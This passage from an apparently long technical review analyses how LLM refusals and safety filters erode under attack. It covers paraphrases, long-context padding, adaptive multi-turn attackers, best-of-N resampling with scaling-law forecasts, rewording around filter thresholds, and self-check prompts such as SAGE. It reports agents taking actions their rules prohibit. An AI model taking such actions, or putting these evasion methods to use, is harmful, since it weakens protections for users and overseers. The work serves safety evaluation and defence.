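Partial answers complicate even that description. They made up 14.4% of Gemma's responses, so some of Gemma's stability may come from requests that it partly answers every time, neither refusing nor fully complying. When Larsen reduced the labels to two, the average flip rate across the models fell from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial answers counted as compliance, and to 11.4% if they counted as refusals. The share of unstable requests fell from about 10% to about 5% under either rule. About half of the apparent middle ground therefore reflects how much help the model gave, which a yes-or-no score has to count as either compliance or refusal.

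Howard and colleagues' results also suggest that requests differ a lot in how easily they get past a model's refusals. They took the prompts that each model refused when it always chose the most likely next token, then drew ten responses to each at a temperature of 2, which makes the choice of words very random. Qwen3.8-27B still refused in 84 to 89% of responses, depending on the test set. If every prompt had had the same chance of producing a non-refusal, more than two thirds of the prompts would have had at least one among their ten responses. The actual share was at most about 38% for each of the seven models. Garbled responses lower the refusal rate but don't count towards the 38%, so they could explain the gap only if they made up more than half of the responses that weren't refusals. Otherwise, the failures were concentrated in a minority of prompts.

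### The same request in other words

Both of these tests kept the wording fixed, but a behaviour can be stable in one wording and fail in another. In an insider-trading scenario that researchers published in 2024, a model is under pressure to trade on confidential information and should refuse. Testers later wrote 200 paraphrases of the scenario, some much shorter or longer than the original and some about the same length, and ran every version 100 times on models from several families. Llama 3.3 agreed to the trade in more than 85% of runs with the published wording but in only about 1% with much shorter paraphrases. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every version every time.

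One explanation is that the published scenario got into the training data of newer models, which learned to continue it instead of refusing. Nobody has shown this. Failure rates also varied among the paraphrases, with Llama 3 and Qwen 3 failing more often on those about as long as the original. Much shorter versions may leave out some of the pressure. But length alone can't explain the pattern, because Claude Haiku 3's failures peaked near the original's length and fell again for much longer versions.

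A success rate for a whole behaviour can hide the same kind of split as an ASR for a whole test set. If half the wordings of a request succeed 85% of the time and the other half 1%, the behaviour's success rate is 43%, although no single wording has a rate near that. A test that uses only one wording could produce a rate of either 85% or 1%.

### Long contexts

Models can now read hundreds of thousands of tokens at once, and safety training mostly uses much shorter texts. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested how extra text affects refusal. They gave four models harmful tasks that required the use of tools, and padded the input with up to 200,000 tokens of irrelevant material. With random tokens placed after the task, the refusal rates moved in different directions:

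- GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of tasks without padding and about 40% with 200,000 tokens, and most of the rise came towards the end of the range.
- Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and declined gradually from 5,000 tokens onwards. The paper's abstract puts the final rate at about 10%, while its main text says that the rate halved.
- DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often up to 50,000 tokens, then jumped to a higher rate near its limit of 128,000.
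- GPT-5 refused most tasks at every length tested.

The abrupt change was in the models' ability to complete tasks. Grok 4 Fast's score on harmless tasks dropped steeply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens and reached zero at 200,000. Its score on harmful tasks dropped in the same way, so although it refused less often, it didn't complete more harmful tasks. Refusal rates are hard to interpret under these conditions. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the extra refusals, and a model that has lost track of its task may neither refuse nor complete the harmful task.

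The type and position of the padding also mattered. Both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast held up better when the padding came before the task. Random tokens are also artificial, so the curves show how sensitive a model is to length more than how it would behave during a long task involving real documents.

### Long conversations

In a conversation, an attacker can adapt to the model's replies. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as agents with access to simulated business tools. A second model played the user and adapted its requests as the conversation went on, for instance by claiming that a manager had approved an action. The conversations lasted 14.7 turns on average. The researchers recorded how often the agent did something its rules prohibited when the conversation was limited to one, four or eight turns, and when it ran in full. The table gives the results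 for five of the 13 models.

| Model | 1 turn | 4 turns | 8 turns | Full conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 11% | 17% | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 24% | 33% | 41% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 18% | 35% | 47% | 58% |

None of the 13 models shows a cliff. A useful way to read such figures comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long patients or machines last. If h(i) is the chance that a conversation which has been safe so far fails at turn i, the share still safe after t turns is

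S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

For Mistral Large 3, h is 18% at the first turn, averages about 7% over the next three turns and 5% over the following four, and then drops to about 3%. A mixture of weak and strong cases would produce this decline, because the weak ones fail early and leave the strong ones. The attacker could also be running out of good ideas.

The steady averages are compatible with abrupt individual failures. Asif and colleagues plotted the timing of 16 failures. The first three came on turn 5, five more came by turn 11, and another five came on turns 12 and 13. These 16 can't be typical, because the researchers found that more than half of Mistral's failures, and a quarter of Claude Opus 4.6's, happened within four turns. Still, they show that agents can behave safely for ten turns or more before taking a prohibited action.

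A longer conversation also gives the attacker more chances to adjust to the agent's replies. When Asif and colleagues used an attacker that couldn't see those replies, the failure rate over the full conversation fell from 22% to 11% for GPT-4o and from 4% to 1% for Claude Opus 4.6. A good part of the danger in a long conversation therefore comes from the attacker's ability to adjust. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) similarly looks beyond length. It found that models such as Gemma-4-26B became less safe over conversations of around 100 turns in which the user kept pursuing the same harmful goal, but it attributes the decline to sustained persistence and doesn't claim that length alone was responsible.

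*Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) uses survival analysis to measure how long a model's answers stay consistent under hostile questioning, though it doesn't measure refusal. In the quarter of conversations that had drifted furthest, half had become inconsistent by about the fourth round. Those that drifted least typically stayed consistent for about eight rounds, the full length of the test.

A single follow-up message can also cause most of the rise in unsafe replies. *TAF-MED* (2026) covers 4,000 three-turn conversations in which a user says they intend to treat themselves. Across all the models tested, 26.4% of first replies, 63.0% of second replies and 53.1% of third replies were unsafe. Among the conversations that began with a safe reply, 61.4% later produced an unsafe one. The rise of 37 percentage points in one turn looks sudden, but three turns provide little evidence of whether the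 failure is sudden or gradual. The partial recovery at the third turn suggests that the content of each message mattered more than the length of the conversation.

The models also differed far more in how long they kept refusing than their first replies suggested. Of the conversations that began with a safe reply, Grok 4.3 later gave unsafe advice in 24.4%, GPT-5.4 Mini in 70.9% and the weakest model in 96.2%. Yet the weakest model gave fewer unsafe first replies than GPT-5.4 Mini, 25.8% compared with 33.8%. Over all three turns, it gave unsafe advice in roughly 97% of conversations, and GPT-5.4 Mini did so in roughly 81%.

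## How does protection erode when an attacker can try again?

After a model refuses a request, the attacker can open a new conversation and ask again, and the model will have no record of the refusal. A program can do this thousands of times. The danger therefore depends less on the chance that one attempt succeeds than on ASR@k, the share of behaviours elicited at least once in k attempts.

### One behaviour at a time

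If each attempt at a behaviour succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, the formula used earlier. The ASR@k of a test set is the average of this probability over its behaviours.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that a behaviour holds out for k attempts is (1 − p)^k. This chance falls exponentially, because each attempt reduces it by the same fraction. When p is small, it halves about every 0.69/p attempts, which is every 69 attempts at p = 1% and about every 6,900 at p = 0.01%.

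A tester who has made M attempts at a behaviour, s of them successful, can estimate its ASR@k for any k up to M. The estimate is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the M include at least one success:

1 − C(M − s, k) / C(M, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With three successes in 100 attempts, the estimated chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 27%. The formula doesn't work for k above M, so the tester needs a theory of how the curve continues.

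The formulas assume that the attempts are separate, and testers can get this wrong without noticing. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Depth, Not Breadth* that they made this mistake themselves. For each behaviour, they had sent models the same fixed text 100 times at a temperature of 0, so that the model always chose the most likely next token. Only tiny numerical differences in the servers' arithmetic could change the answers, so the 100 attempts were effectively one attempt repeated. Every stored answer was genuine, and reading the answers did not reveal the problem. They reran the tests at a temperature of 1 and now recommend that testers divide the number of distinct answers per behaviour by the number of attempts. In their corrected main tests, the median ratio was between 0.97 and 1.

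### A power law in the average

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made up to 10,000 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set, randomly altering the request's surface form each time. People reviewed the answers that a judge model flagged. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, a single attempt with the unaltered request succeeded for 0.6% of the requests. With random alterations, at least one attempt succeeded for 41% of the requests within 100 attempts and for 78% within 10,000.

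For most of the models they tested, a power law fitted the curve well:

−log(ASR@k) = a × k^(−b)

Under a power law, each tenfold increase in the number of attempts, k, divides −log(ASR@k) by the same factor. The two Claude figures imply that b is about 0.28, which makes that factor about 1.9. When ASR@k is close to 100%, −log(ASR@k) nearly equals 1 − ASR@k, the share of behaviours still unbroken.

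This is puzzling if resistance to each request falls exponentially. Suppose all 159 requests had the same success rate. An ASR@100 of 41% would then mean a success rate of about 0.5% per attempt, and ASR@k would reach 99.5% by 1,000 attempts. The chance that all 10,000 attempts at a given request failed would be less than one in a billion billion, but in the experiment they all failed for 22% of the requests.

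### How exponentials add up to a power law

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the discrepancy to differences between behaviours. A mixture of radioactive substances shows the same effect. Each substance decays exponentially, but the short-lived ones disappear first, so the mixture decays more and more slowly.

To make this precise, let f(p) be the density of per-behaviour success rates, so that the area under f between two values is the share of behaviours whose p lies between them. The share unbroken after k attempts is

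1 − ASR@k = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp, with p running from 0 to 1.

When k is large, (1 − p)^k is close to zero unless p is around 1/k or smaller. After 1,000 attempts, a behaviour with p = 1% has a 0.004% chance of remaining unbroken, while one with p = 0.01% has a 90% chance. The unbroken share is therefore roughly the share of behaviours with p below 1/k.

Now suppose that f(p) is close to C × p^(b − 1) when p is near zero. The share of behaviours with p below 1/k is then (C/b) × k^(−b), which is a power law in k. Doing the integral properly changes only the constant. Schaeffer and colleagues proved the connection in both directions:

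- **Sufficiency.** If f(p) ≈ C × p^(b − 1) as p approaches zero, then −log(ASR@k) ≈ C × Γ(b) × k^(−b) for large k.
- **Necessity.** If −log(ASR@k) ≈ A × k^(−b) for large k, then f(p) ≈ (A / Γ(b)) × p^(b − 1) as p approaches zero, given some mild conditions on f.

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. In words, the average follows a power law if, and essentially only if, the density of nearly invulnerable behaviours also follows one, and either exponent determines the other.

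The exponent b describes how heavily success rates cluster near zero. If they are spread evenly, b is 1, and doubling the attempts halves the unbroken share. If they pile up towards zero, b is below 1, and the unbroken share falls more slowly. At b = 0.28, halving it takes about 12 times as many attempts.

The spread of success rates also makes the average ASR@k rise more gradually. For a single behaviour with a small p, ASR@k climbs from 5% to 95% as the number of attempts grows 58-fold. If all behaviours had the same small p, the average would rise just as quickly, within a narrow part of a logarithmic axis running from one attempt to a million. The actual rise is more gradual because some behaviours take far more attempts to elicit than others.

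Schaeffer and colleagues checked the explanation on Hughes and colleagues' data for Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B, and on mathematics problems attempted by a family of small open models. For most of the models, curves with the required concentration near zero fitted the success rates well. The curves also needed an upper limit, because the highest success rate in most of the distributions was only about 1% or 10%. Those distributions have many values near zero but none near 100%, so they are not bimodal.

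Llama 3 8B was the exception. Its ASR@k rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that every request succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so there were too few nearly invulnerable requests to slow the rise in the average. That is hard to reconcile with the 94% that Hughes and colleagues report for a Llama model of this size. The human review may explain the difference, since it reclassified as harmless some responses that the judge had counted as successful attacks.

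Hughes and colleagues stopped attacking a request once the judge had found a harmful answer, so they often had to estimate that request's p from a single success, even after many attempts. Such data can show that requests differ enormously, but they are weak evidence on whether any one request's resistance falls exponentially.

### Forecasting from a hundred attempts

If the power law holds, a tester can measure the start of the curve and calculate the rest. Hughes and colleagues fitted their formula to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the result of the full run, which was 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The average error was 4.6 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models on which the attack's final success rate was highest.

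Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, start from the distribution of success rates instead. Their method, SABER, assumes that the rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1:

f(p) ∝ p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1)

The number α controls the shape near 0 and β the shape near 1, and the mean is α/(α + β). Near zero the density is proportional to p^(α − 1), so by Schaeffer and colleagues' theorem the average follows a power law with exponent α. For the Beta distribution there is also an exact formula:

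ASR@k = 1 − [Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + k)] / [Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + k)]

For large k this is close to 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × k^(−α).

Among behaviours that have survived k attempts, the next attempt succeeds with probability α/(α + β + k). This chance shrinks as k grows because the weak behaviours drop out, even though none of the remaining ones gets stronger. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, the mean success probability is 10%, the same as for the invented systems A and B described earlier, and the curve is as follows.

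| Attempts (k) | ASR@k | Chance that the next attempt breaks an unbroken behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 10 | 26% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 41% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 53% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.001% |

At 100 attempts, the figure was over 99.9% for system A and still 10% for system B. In the Beta example, about half the behaviours have a success rate below 0.1%, and just over 1% have a rate above 90%.

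SABER works in three steps. The tester makes n attempts at every behaviour and counts the successes. A program then finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. Finally, the tester projects from the measured ASR@n to a larger number of attempts N:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

In the example, 59% of behaviours are unbroken after 100 attempts. Multiplying that by (100/1,000)^0.1, or 0.79, gives 47% unbroken after 1,000 attempts. The other 53% are broken, as the table shows.

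The simpler alternative to the Beta fit is to put each behaviour's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^N, but this wrongly treats behaviours with no observed successes as permanently safe. A behaviour with no successes in 100 attempts could easily have a true success rate of 1%, and 1,000 attempts would then almost certainly produce at least one success. The Beta fit uses the counts from all behaviours to estimate how many such behaviours there are.

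Feng and colleagues tested SABER on the same 159 HarmBench requests in twelve combinations of three automated attacks, two target models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini) and two judges. They used 100 attempts per request to forecast the attack success rate at 1,000 attempts. SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simpler method. In the six combinations where the true rate was above 97%, the average error was 0.8 points for SABER and 6.7 for the simpler method. In the other six, it was 2.5 points for SABER and about 17 for the simpler method. SABER's largest error was a forecast of 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%.

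The results also show why a single attempt is a poor basis for ranking attacks. Against GPT-4.1 mini, one attack did better than another on the first attempt but had fallen behind by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 75% of the requests, while the other attack had succeeded on 93%.

The exponent α matters even more for a developer deciding how many attempts to allow. Feng and colleagues' formula implies that risk grows slowly when α is small, although they write that it grows quickly. Halving the unbroken share takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts, or about six times as many at α = 0.4 and about a thousand times at α = 0.1.

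### Does the curve bend?

The curve is unlikely to change shape much over a tenfold extrapolation. Researchers disagree about whether a power law describes it over longer ranges.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report two regimes. When they sent Llama and OLMo models plain harmful requests, the unbroken share fell as a power of k. When they added a specially optimised string of text to the requests, it could fall much faster, following

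1 − ASR@k ≈ c × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

where c, ν and μ are constants. The power k^(−ν) dominates at first, and the exponential takes over once k is well above 1/μ. Halder and colleagues derive this from an assumption about the safest behaviours. If some behaviours have success rates arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and the formula reduces to Schaeffer and colleagues' power law. If even the safest behaviour has some minimum success rate, then μ is above zero, and for small values it is roughly equal to that minimum. On this account, a weak attack leaves some behaviours almost perfectly safe, while a strong one gives every behaviour a floor.

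The model's strength also mattered. Under attack, the curve for Llama 3.2 3B clearly departed from a power law, while the curve for a stronger OpenAI model, which Halder and colleagues call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to one. They conclude that the exponential regime appears when the attack is strong relative to the model's safety training.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both the power law and the explanation for the crossover. Its theory borrows from the physics of particles escaping over energy barriers. Each request has an effective barrier E and a success rate of about e^(−E), and the barriers follow a bell curve with mean μ_E and standard deviation σ_E. The success rates are therefore log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve). As p approaches zero, a log-normal density shrinks faster than any power of p, so the average never settles into a power law. Its local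 exponent, the slope of the curve on a log-log plot, keeps rising roughly in proportion to log k.

Biroli fitted the theory to five open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. The longest tests used instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, with 400 harmful requests from the AdvBench test set and up to 10,000 attempts per request. The attack added random noise to the model's numerical representation of the request. The measured exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred, and it never levelled off.

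How quickly repeated attempts erode protection depends heavily on how much success rates vary between requests. Biroli tuned the noise so that single-attempt success rates would be similar across models, and the fitted rates for both Qwen models are near 5%. For the 3B model, the fitted spread, σ_E, is 0.55, so about two thirds of the requests have success rates within a factor of 1.7 of the median. For the 7B model, σ_E is 1.76 and the factor is nearly 6. In Biroli's equation, those values give an ASR@100 of about 97% for the 3B model and 63% for the 7B, because the wider spread leaves more requests that are very hard to break. Biroli suggests that developers might accept weak protection on some requests in return for extremely strong protection on a few others, but that would be a poor trade if the weakly protected requests include help with a nerve agent.

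These success rates count answers that a judge flagged as unsafe, not confirmed harm. The main judge in Biroli's tests flagged 4.4% of answers, but when people checked a sample from the 3B model, only 14% of the flagged answers were harmful. The 3B model's narrow spread may reflect the judge's errors as much as the model's refusals. A stricter judge flagged 0.3% of answers, and people agreed with it 79% of the time. The exponent also kept rising under the stricter judge, so lenient labels don't fully explain the drift.

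Biroli attributes the exponential crossover to the size of the test set. With a finite number of requests, P, the unbroken share is a sum of P exponentials. Once the attack has had enough attempts to break nearly all of them, the hardest request dominates the sum, and the unbroken share becomes

1 − ASR@k ≈ (1 − p_hardest)^k / P

This is a pure exponential, whatever law the wider population of harmful requests follows. Biroli tested the idea by repeating the analysis on random subsets of the requests. The bend moved to larger k as the subsets grew. If there were a true minimum success rate, the bend would have stayed in roughly the same place.

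That is good evidence about Biroli's own data, but it isn't conclusive for Halder and colleagues' attacks, because Biroli says the theory does not cover attacks that refine their text step by step. The strings that Halder and colleagues added came from two such methods. The test-set explanation could still account for their results. An effective string raises the success rate of even the hardest request, which would make the bend appear earlier, within the range they tested. Repeating their experiment with ten times as many requests would help show whether the floor is real or a result of the small test set.

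A judge's mistakes can also put a floor under the measured success rate. If the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers, a behaviour that never yields anything harmful has a 63% chance of counting as broken within 1,000 attempts and a 99% chance within 5,000. Every behaviour in the test set then has a measured success rate of at least 0.1% per attempt, and the curve must eventually become exponential. Halder and colleagues relied on Mistral 7B as a judge, so this could explain some of their crossover. Human review of every flagged answer removes the floor but can create a false plateau. Hughes and colleagues saw their curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 level off because they had stopped attacking some requests after an answer that reviewers later judged harmless.

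### How much better are the newer forecasts?

Biroli also compared the log-normal theory with a Beta fit, using at most 100 variations of each request to forecast the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 variations. For the two Qwen models, the log-normal forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.2, and the Beta forecasts by a factor of 1.7 for the 3B model and nearly 2 for the 7B. With stricter labels the log-normal theory still did better, and a simple power law was off by as much as a factor of 20.

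This is weaker evidence against SABER than it seems, because the two papers measure error differently. If the true unbroken share is 1% and the forecast is 2%, Biroli counts the error as a factor of 2, while Feng and colleagues count it as one percentage point. On the 3B model, the two theories were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. Beyond that, less than 0.1% of the requests remained unbroken, which is less than half a request out of 400. The disagreement is more serious for the 7B model, where the forecasts diverged within a few hundred attempts.

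The log-normal forecast also required many answers. Biroli drew 300 answers to each of the 100 variations, so predicting the outcome of 10,000 attempts took 30,000 answers per request. SABER used only 100 per request, but it predicted only up to ten times as many attempts as it had measured.

### One group of behaviours or two?

In both the Beta and log-normal theories, success rates vary smoothly across behaviours. Zhang and colleagues argue that their data don't fit this pattern. They made 100 attempts at each of 100 HarmBench behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with each model prompted to check requests for harm as a defence. To estimate the effect of more attempts, they fitted a Beta distribution plus a separate group of behaviours that never fail.

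| Model | Measured ASR@100 | Fitted ASR@100 | Forecast for 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22% | 18.9% | 21.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15% | 9.3% | 14.4% |

The fit failed on the data it came from. For all three models, the forecast for 1,000 attempts was lower than the measured result at 100, which is impossible because extra attempts can't undo an earlier success. Zhang and colleagues therefore drew no conclusions about larger numbers of attempts. They attribute the failure to a bimodal distribution, in which some behaviours fail on nearly every attempt and a long tail fail rarely.

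Their totals show that the first of those peaks, behaviours that fail on nearly every attempt, can only be small. On Llama, 469 of the 10,000 attempts succeeded, spread over 67 behaviours. If "nearly every attempt" means at least 95 in 100, at most four behaviours can have failed that often. The limit is one behaviour for Qwen, which had 177 successes, and none for Gemma, which had 22. The median for the 67 Llama behaviours was four successes in 100 attempts. Most behaviours seem to have failed rarely or never, with a long tail that failed more often, much as Larsen found for plain requests without any attack.

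The poor fit may instead come from the fitting method. Zhang and colleagues chose their curve to match summary statistics such as the mean and spread of the success rates, which a few very weak behaviours can dominate. Feng and colleagues' method uses the full set of counts and starts its projection from the measured ASR@100, so it always matches that point. An ordinary Beta distribution with α = 0.43 and β = 8.74 has the same mean as the Llama data, 4.7%, and gives an ASR@100 of about 67%. The failed fit therefore doesn't rule out a Beta distribution, though this match doesn't prove that it is right, because two adjustable parameters can usually match two measurements.

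### What the rival theories predict

Suppose testers have made 100 attempts at each behaviour and broken half of the behaviours. Suppose also that the unbroken share is falling with a local exponent of 0.3, so 1% more attempts reduces it by 0.3%. The table continues this invented curve in four ways, all with the same height and slope at 100 attempts.

| Assumption about the unbroken behaviours | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 |
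|---|---|---|
| 30% of all behaviours can never be broken, and the rest follow a power law | 66% | 69% |
| The exponent stays at 0.3, as with a Beta distribution | 75% | 87% |
| The exponent rises steadily with log k to 0.6 at 10,000 attempts, as in Biroli's theory | 79% | 94% |
| Every behaviour has a success rate of at least about 0.1%, as in Halder and colleagues' exponential regime | 87% | over 99.99% |

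The assumptions differ mainly in how many behaviours have success rates well below 1%, and 100 attempts reveal little about rates that low. A behaviour with no successes in 100 attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from zero to about 3%, at the 95% confidence level.

The best precautions for a developer depend on which forecast is right. If 30% of behaviours are unbreakable, a cap of 1,000 attempts per user protects little more than a cap of 10,000, and the effort is better spent on fixing the behaviours that fail. With a fixed or slowly rising exponent, every reduction in the cap protects more behaviours, with no sudden change at any particular number. With a floor of 0.1%, about one behaviour in eight is still unbroken at 1,000 attempts and practically none at 10,000. This is the end of a steep drop on a logarithmic axis, and a cap protects those last behaviours only if it is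 low enough and attackers can't get round it by opening more accounts.

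## How do prompt defences and filters fail?

A filter turns a text into a number and compares it with a threshold. If s(x) is the filter's estimate of the probability that text x is harmful, and t is the threshold, the rule is

block x if s(x) ≥ t

A filter with a threshold of 0.5 blocks a text that scores 0.51 and passes one that scores 0.49, so each verdict is all-or-nothing. A small change in wording can reverse the verdict if the score is close to the threshold or very sensitive to wording.

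In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six open filters that score how safe a model's answer is, and found that the scores can be very sensitive to wording. The filters had 1 to 9 billion parameters and came from the Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma families. One filter gave 0.98 to a plain apology for not answering, but only 0.41, on the unsafe side of the threshold, to a sentence declining to have an unsafe conversation.

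The researchers then had a language model paraphrase a set of answers, and counted how often at least one paraphrase got the opposite label. This happened for fewer than 1% of the answers a filter had rated confidently safe, but for 36 to 75% of those rated confidently unsafe, depending on the filter. The 36 to 75% range is rough, because rates such as 50.00% and 75.00% suggest that few answers were in that group, and some of the paper's example paraphrases change the meaning. Still, a confident score doesn't show that it would take a large change in wording to move a text across the filter's threshold.

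An attacker can exploit this by rewording a request. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and each rewording shifts the request's harm score at random, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. A request with an average score of 0.6 gets through in 16% of wordings, so a hundred wordings are practically certain to include one that passes. A request with an average score of 0.8 gets through in 0.13% of wordings, so a hundred wordings have a 13% chance of including one that passes. Resending the same wording doesn't help, because its score doesn't change.

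### The cost of blocking more

Lowering a filter's threshold makes it block more harmful texts, but also more harmless ones. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compared several filters on the same items. ShieldGemma 9B flagged 3.8% of the harmless items and missed 50.2% of the harmful ones, while WildGuard 7B flagged 13.1% and missed 10.9%.

Some filters leave little room for such adjustments. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8% of the scores from one text and image filter, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, were practically 0 or 1. When the researchers limited it to flagging 1% of harmless items, it caught about a tenth as many harmful ones as before. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) reports a similar drop for reasoning models that, at their normal setting, flag more harmless items than permitted.

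Ties between scores cause the drop. Suppose that 80% of harmful items and 3% of harmless ones all score exactly 1. Flagging this group would exceed a 1% limit on false positives, so a developer with that limit has to let the whole group through, and detection falls from 80% to almost nothing. This is a cliff, but it appears when the developer tightens the limit on false positives, without any attacker.

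### Asking the model to check itself

A self-checking prompt has no score or threshold for the developer to adjust. *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (2025) introduced one such prompt, SAGE, which wraps each request in an instruction to assess it for harm, then refuse or help accordingly. The model writes its assessment and its answer in a single response. The paper reports that SAGE stopped 99% of attacks on average across six models.

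Zhang and colleagues' results in the previous section came from testing SAGE, a self-checking defence, on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They also tested it on Llama 3.3 70B. Their main attack disguised each request as a programming exercise and sent the same text every time. On the three smaller models, a single attempt succeeded less than 5% of the time, but repeating the disguised request 100 times produced the rates reported earlier, from 15% on Gemma to 67% on Llama 8B. On the same models, 100 attempts with randomly altered letters instead of the disguise elicited at most 3% of behaviours.

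How well SAGE works depends on whether the model acts on its own assessment. In a later round of the experiment, Qwen and Gemma opened with a refusal in 97.3% of attempts, the larger Llama in 69.5% and the smaller one in 33.3%. The smaller Llama often wrote the requested analysis but never refused. The share of behaviours elicited was 59% for the smaller Llama, 25% for the larger one, 17% for Qwen and 12% for Gemma.

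The wording of the defence matters too. Zhang and colleagues tried two variants of the SAGE prompt, one that asked only for a verdict and one that kept the analysis but required a verdict at the end. Both weakened the defence on all four models, although the researchers had predicted that both would strengthen it. On Qwen, requiring a verdict at the end raised the number of behaviours elicited from 22 to 86.

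### Fewer behaviours or longer odds

A defence can stop an attacker from eliciting some behaviours at all, or it can make each attempt less likely to succeed while leaving most behaviours possible to elicit. Zhang and colleagues compared SAGE with SemanticSmooth, which paraphrases the request five times, collects the model's responses and takes a majority vote. The table gives their results for the programming disguise.

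| Model | Defence | Attempts that succeeded | Behaviours elicited within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 50.0% | 95% |
| | SemanticSmooth | 32.6% | 93% |
| | SAGE | 4.7% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 49.7% | 96% |
| | SemanticSmooth | 33.1% | 92% |
| | SAGE | 1.8% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 51.7% | 97% |
| | SemanticSmooth | 2.8% | 54% |
| | SAGE | 0.2% | 15% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 60.6% | 92% |
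| | SAGE | 3.2% | 22% |

On Llama 8B and Qwen, SemanticSmooth stopped about a third of the attempts that would have succeeded, but an attacker with 100 attempts still elicited nearly every behaviour. With SAGE, 100 attempts were not enough to elicit 74 of Qwen's 96 vulnerable behaviours. SemanticSmooth may be weaker in practice, because its voting step was given the original, undisguised request, which a real defender wouldn't have.

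SAGE also stopped far more individual attempts, which explains part of the contrast but not all of it. On the larger Llama, SAGE let through 316 attempts, spread over 22 behaviours, while SemanticSmooth on Gemma let through about 275, spread over 54. Although the models differ, the comparison shows that two defences with nearly the same attack success rate can leave very different numbers of behaviours exposed.

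On Gemma, Zhang and colleagues compared SAGE with Llama Guard 3 8B, a filter that checks the request before it reaches the model. The share of attempts that failed was 99.8% with SAGE and 95.6% with the filter, but the attacker elicited 12 of the 100 behaviours with SAGE and 10 with the filter. This two-behaviour difference is too small to rank the defences, but someone who saw only the percentages would expect the attacker to elicit far more behaviours with the filter.

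The 23 successes against SAGE were spread thinly, with about two per behaviour. The 444 against the filter averaged about 44 per behaviour, close to the 52% success rate on Gemma with no defence. Once a disguised request passed the filter, Gemma was almost unprotected. An attacker who wants many harmful answers would therefore prefer to face the filter, but the two defences are about equally vulnerable to an attacker who needs only one.

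### Why a redrawn verdict leaks

SAGE's verdict is part of the model's answer, so chance affects both. An attacker who sends the same text again gets a new answer and a new verdict. A separate filter normally gives the same text the same verdict.

Let q be the chance that the verdict lets a request through, and a the chance that the model then gives a harmful answer. Suppose both are the same for every behaviour, and draws are independent. If each attempt redraws the verdict,

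ASR@k = 1 − (1 − qa)^k

If the verdict is fixed for each behaviour, q is the share of behaviours whose text passes, and

ASR@k = q × [1 − (1 − a)^k]

The cumulative ASR rises towards 100% with enough attempts if the verdict is redrawn each time, but it can never exceed q if the verdict is fixed. With q = 5% and a = 50%, both defences have an ASR of 2.5% on the first attempt. After 100 attempts, attacks have succeeded at least once on 92% of behaviours with the redrawn verdict and 5% with the fixed one.

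To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues set the protected model's temperature to 0, which removes nearly all the randomness from its answers. They compared SAGE with SelfDefend, which uses a separate model, always at temperature 0, to judge harm. The table gives the number of behaviours elicited within 100 attempts at temperature 1 and at temperature 0.

| Model | No defence | SAGE (redrawn verdict) | SelfDefend (fixed verdict) |
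|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 → 83 | 59 → 16 | 21 → 13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98 → 86 | 17 → 1 | 20 → 16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 97 → 74 | 12 → 0 | 21 → 17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95 → 81 | 25 → 14 | 18 → 15 |

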